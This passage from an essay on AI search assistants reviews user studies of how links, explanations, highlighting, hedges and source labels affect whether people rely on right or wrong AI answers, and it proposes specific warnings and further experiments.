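| Links only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Links alone made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Explanations made people agree more with both. By these figures, links with an explanation still work better than links alone if the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time. But an assistant with one poor source for a surprising claim may well be right less often than that. It should then probably give the claim and its source briefly, without a persuasive explanation.

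An explanation can also help readers notice that an answer is wrong. Theta wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When a wrong answer's explanation contradicted itself, 70% of people agreed with the answer, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so something else about those three questions may account for part of the gap. Even so, an assistant that finds two conflicting figures should show both, because the conflict gives readers a reason to check.

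Explaining the case against a claim may also help. Si et al. (2024) found in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* that giving people arguments on both sides reduced overreliance on the AI, but did not work significantly better than giving them ordinary search results.

Most of Kim and colleagues' participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none.

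The links in this experiment were all real and relevant, and the pages were mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one could discover Theta's mistake. If the assistant's mistake comes from the page itself, opening the link may only confirm it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether links protect readers from weak sources.

### Marking the doubtful parts

Another group in Li and Aral's experiment saw answers with coloured highlighting. Green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The researchers added the colours themselves, using orange for claims with conflicting evidence online. Overall, highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points and willingness to share by 0.179.

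Li and Aral write that trust fell whether the answers had only orange highlighting or both orange and green. Their figures suggest that almost all of the fall came from the answers with only orange, which scored 0.338 points lower than those with both colours. If each version appeared about half the time, answers with both colours had nearly the same trust score as answers with no highlighting. The green passages may have offset the effect of the orange ones.

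Lower trust was partly reasonable, since the orange claims were disputed. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so the results don't show whether they doubted only the orange sentences or the entire answer. Participants who saw highlighted answers also spent about five seconds less on each question than those who saw plain text. The researchers had removed the links from the highlighted answers, so participants couldn't open a source to check an orange claim.

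The second car-buying experiment in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* produced a much better result. Its 120 participants used an AI search tool to compare three pairs of cars. For the third pair, the tool usually gave a wrong measurement at first. For some participants, the tool marked in red any number the model had given a probability of 50% or less. For others, it also marked the more probable numbers in green.

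| Highlighting | Chose the right car from the third pair |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

On the two routine comparisons, accuracy was similarly high in all three groups, so the marks reduced reliance on wrong answers without noticeably reducing reliance on right ones. They worked mainly because they led people to search again. Among people who asked the third question in a single search, 15 of the 31 who saw highlighting followed up in a useful way, compared with 2 of the 19 who didn't see it.

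However, the marks were unusually accurate. The researchers had secretly given the tool the correct measurements for everything except the first search about the third pair, so it was seldom unsure of a correct number. A real assistant would mark some correct numbers and miss some wrong ones. It could, for example, confidently copy a false number from a poor web page.

### General warnings

General warnings have worked less well. In Li and Aral's experiment, one group read an introduction to Google's AI search that included its limitations, such as misinterpreting facts. Their average trust was almost the same as that of people who had not read it, but the introduction also described the system's strengths, so it was not purely a warning. In Todkar's survey of 52 people, *The Transparency Trap* (2026), the position of a standard disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people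 said it influenced them, and some took it as a sign of honesty.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports a randomised trial of three ways to reduce reliance on AI advice: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. The 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated numbers from images. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the test, but appropriate reliance generally did not improve. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have, or after rejecting its advice when it was right.

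Highlighting specific words therefore doesn't always work. It may have worked better in the car experiment because readers can easily look up a doubtful measurement, but not a doubtful step in a logic puzzle. A warning is more likely to help if the reader can act on it.

Expressing doubt in an answer may prompt people to check its source. In a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, adding "I'm not sure" raised the share of answers for which people opened the source from 30% to 70%. The study had only six participants, so the result justifies a larger study but is too weak to base a product on.

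### The same hedge in different languages

The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited people who spoke English and one of French, German or Japanese, 45 for each language pair. Participants saw a geography question and the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

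In a separate test, the researchers measured how often confidently worded answers to exam questions were wrong. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of how often a confident answer would be both wrong and believed. These are the figures for GPT-4o:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on confident wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Confident answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
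| Estimated share both wrong and believed | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The multiplication assumes that people are equally likely to rely on right and wrong answers if both sound confident. The experiment couldn't test this, because participants saw only the opening words. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its error rates are a poor guide to current models, but how people interpret the wording has probably changed less.

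GPT-4o hedged most often in Japanese, where 59% of its answers used weak wording. But bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedges did less to discourage reliance than their number suggests. A list of the probabilities that English-speaking readers attach to each hedge therefore can't simply be translated.

Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely on a plain statement even more than on one with a phrase like "I'm certain", which means readers already treat an answer without a hedge as very confident.

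### Describing the source to the reader

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) ran the closest test of a source label. They told people whether an answer had identifiable sources, but did not label particular websites. They prepared a better and a worse answer to each of 30 questions. The worse answers covered only one aspect of the subject or came from the model's memory without any documents.

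Participants chose the answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair again with accurate notes. For example, some of the better answers came with a list of supporting passages, while some of the worse ones had a note that the response "has no traceable origin". Participants preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and 165 with them.

That is a large improvement, though people still failed to choose the better answer 45% of the time. The study was small, and six of its 21 participants made 180 of the 300 comparisons. Participants saw the same pair twice with only the notes added, which may have encouraged them to change their minds. Some said that sources didn't matter for questions of opinion.

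A label can also affect trust for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In *Label Over Logic?*, people read comments with and without logical fallacies. Average trust was 3.69 for comments labeled as human-written, 2.88 for those labeled as AI-written and 2.71 for those without a label. People were slightly less confident about comments with fallacies, but this difference was clear only in the group without labels. The labels may have distracted readers from the arguments, although a direct test of this was inconclusive. These labels described a comment's author, so readers might respond differently to source labels such as "government register" or "anonymous website".

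Only some of these studies can show whether a design improves readers' judgements:

| Study | What people did | Did it separate reliance on right and wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Aral | Rated their trust and willingness to share | No |
| Ding and colleagues | Rated their trust | No |
| Rathi and colleagues | Chose to rely on an answer or look it up | No, they combined reliance with error rates from another test |
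| Łajewska and Balog | Chose the more trustworthy of two answers | Partly, because one answer was better |
| Kim and colleagues | Gave a final answer | Yes |
| *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* | Chose a car | Yes |

None of these experiments varied the quality of the source while keeping the claim the same. A researcher could do this with true and false recall notices, some from an official register and some from anonymous pages. Readers would see a plain link, a general hedge or a description of the source, then decide whether to stop using the product. If the description works, readers should believe fewer of the false notices from anonymous pages and about as many of the true ones from the register. The researcher should also include true notices from anonymous pages, because a description that makes readers ignore those could be dangerous.

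### Links, labels and warnings in practice

Until someone runs that experiment, choosing the best design is partly a matter of judgement. The strongest evidence is that most people don't open links, so information about a weak source should be in the sentence that relies on it. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* found that answers with flagged sources stayed on topic as well as the others did, so readers can't easily infer a source's weakness from the rest of the answer.

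A label should describe a fact that the system can check, such as "the manufacturer's website" or "an unsigned page". A word like "trusted" or a green tick can lead readers to stop thinking about the claim. The system should also check that the page supports the sentence before adding the label.

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, five citations raised trust no more than one did. People were more likely to check at least one citation when there were five, but this may be because they had more numbers to pass the mouse over by accident. Readers seldom notice a bad link, so each extra link is another chance to mislead them. An assistant should cite the page that best supports each claim and add a second if it is independent.

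A specific warning could have helped in the car experiments, where the AI tool tended to confuse cargo space with the rear seats up and with them folded down. Instead of a notice that AI can make mistakes, it could have written:

> The cargo space looks unusually small for a car this size. The figure may be for the space with the rear seats up, so it's worth checking the manufacturer's specifications for the space with them folded.

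With this warning, the reader knows which mistake to look for and where. An assistant can write a warning this specific only when it has identified a possible error, but it can usually detect when it has found only one page or when two pages disagree.

### Whether visible doubt drives users away

AI companies have a commercial reason to avoid warnings, because users may prefer a competitor that sounds more certain. A careful assistant also can't protect people who have stopped using it. Li and Aral's results give these objections to warnings some support, since highlighting made people less willing to trust and share the answers.

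In the second car experiment, the average rating for reliability was 4.1 out of 5 without highlighting, 3.8 with red marks and 4.0 with both colours. Ratings for the overall experience were 4.2, 3.9 and 3.7, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant, but each group had only about 40 people, so a modest loss of satisfaction is quite possible. About twice as many people chose the right car with highlighting as without it.

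Showing sources may please users. Kim and colleagues' participants rated the justification for correct answers at 2.6 out of 7 when the answers had neither links nor an explanation, and 4.5 when they had links. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 71% to 34%. A company could therefore show more evidence without necessarily making its product less popular, and save warnings for the claims that need them.

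Users often don't notice when an assistant misleads them. In the first car experiment, people rated their experience with the AI tool 4.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for the search engine, even though about half of them had just chosen the wrong car. A company that adjusts its assistant to satisfy users like these may remove the warnings that would have helped them.

People's satisfaction could change after they discover a mistake, but none of these experiments followed participants long enough to find out. A company could give specific warnings to a random half of its users and compare how many in each half are still using the assistant six months later. It should also check a sample of the answers that users relied on. Li and Aral point out that only the search companies can run such experiments on their own products, and they are unlikely to publish the results.
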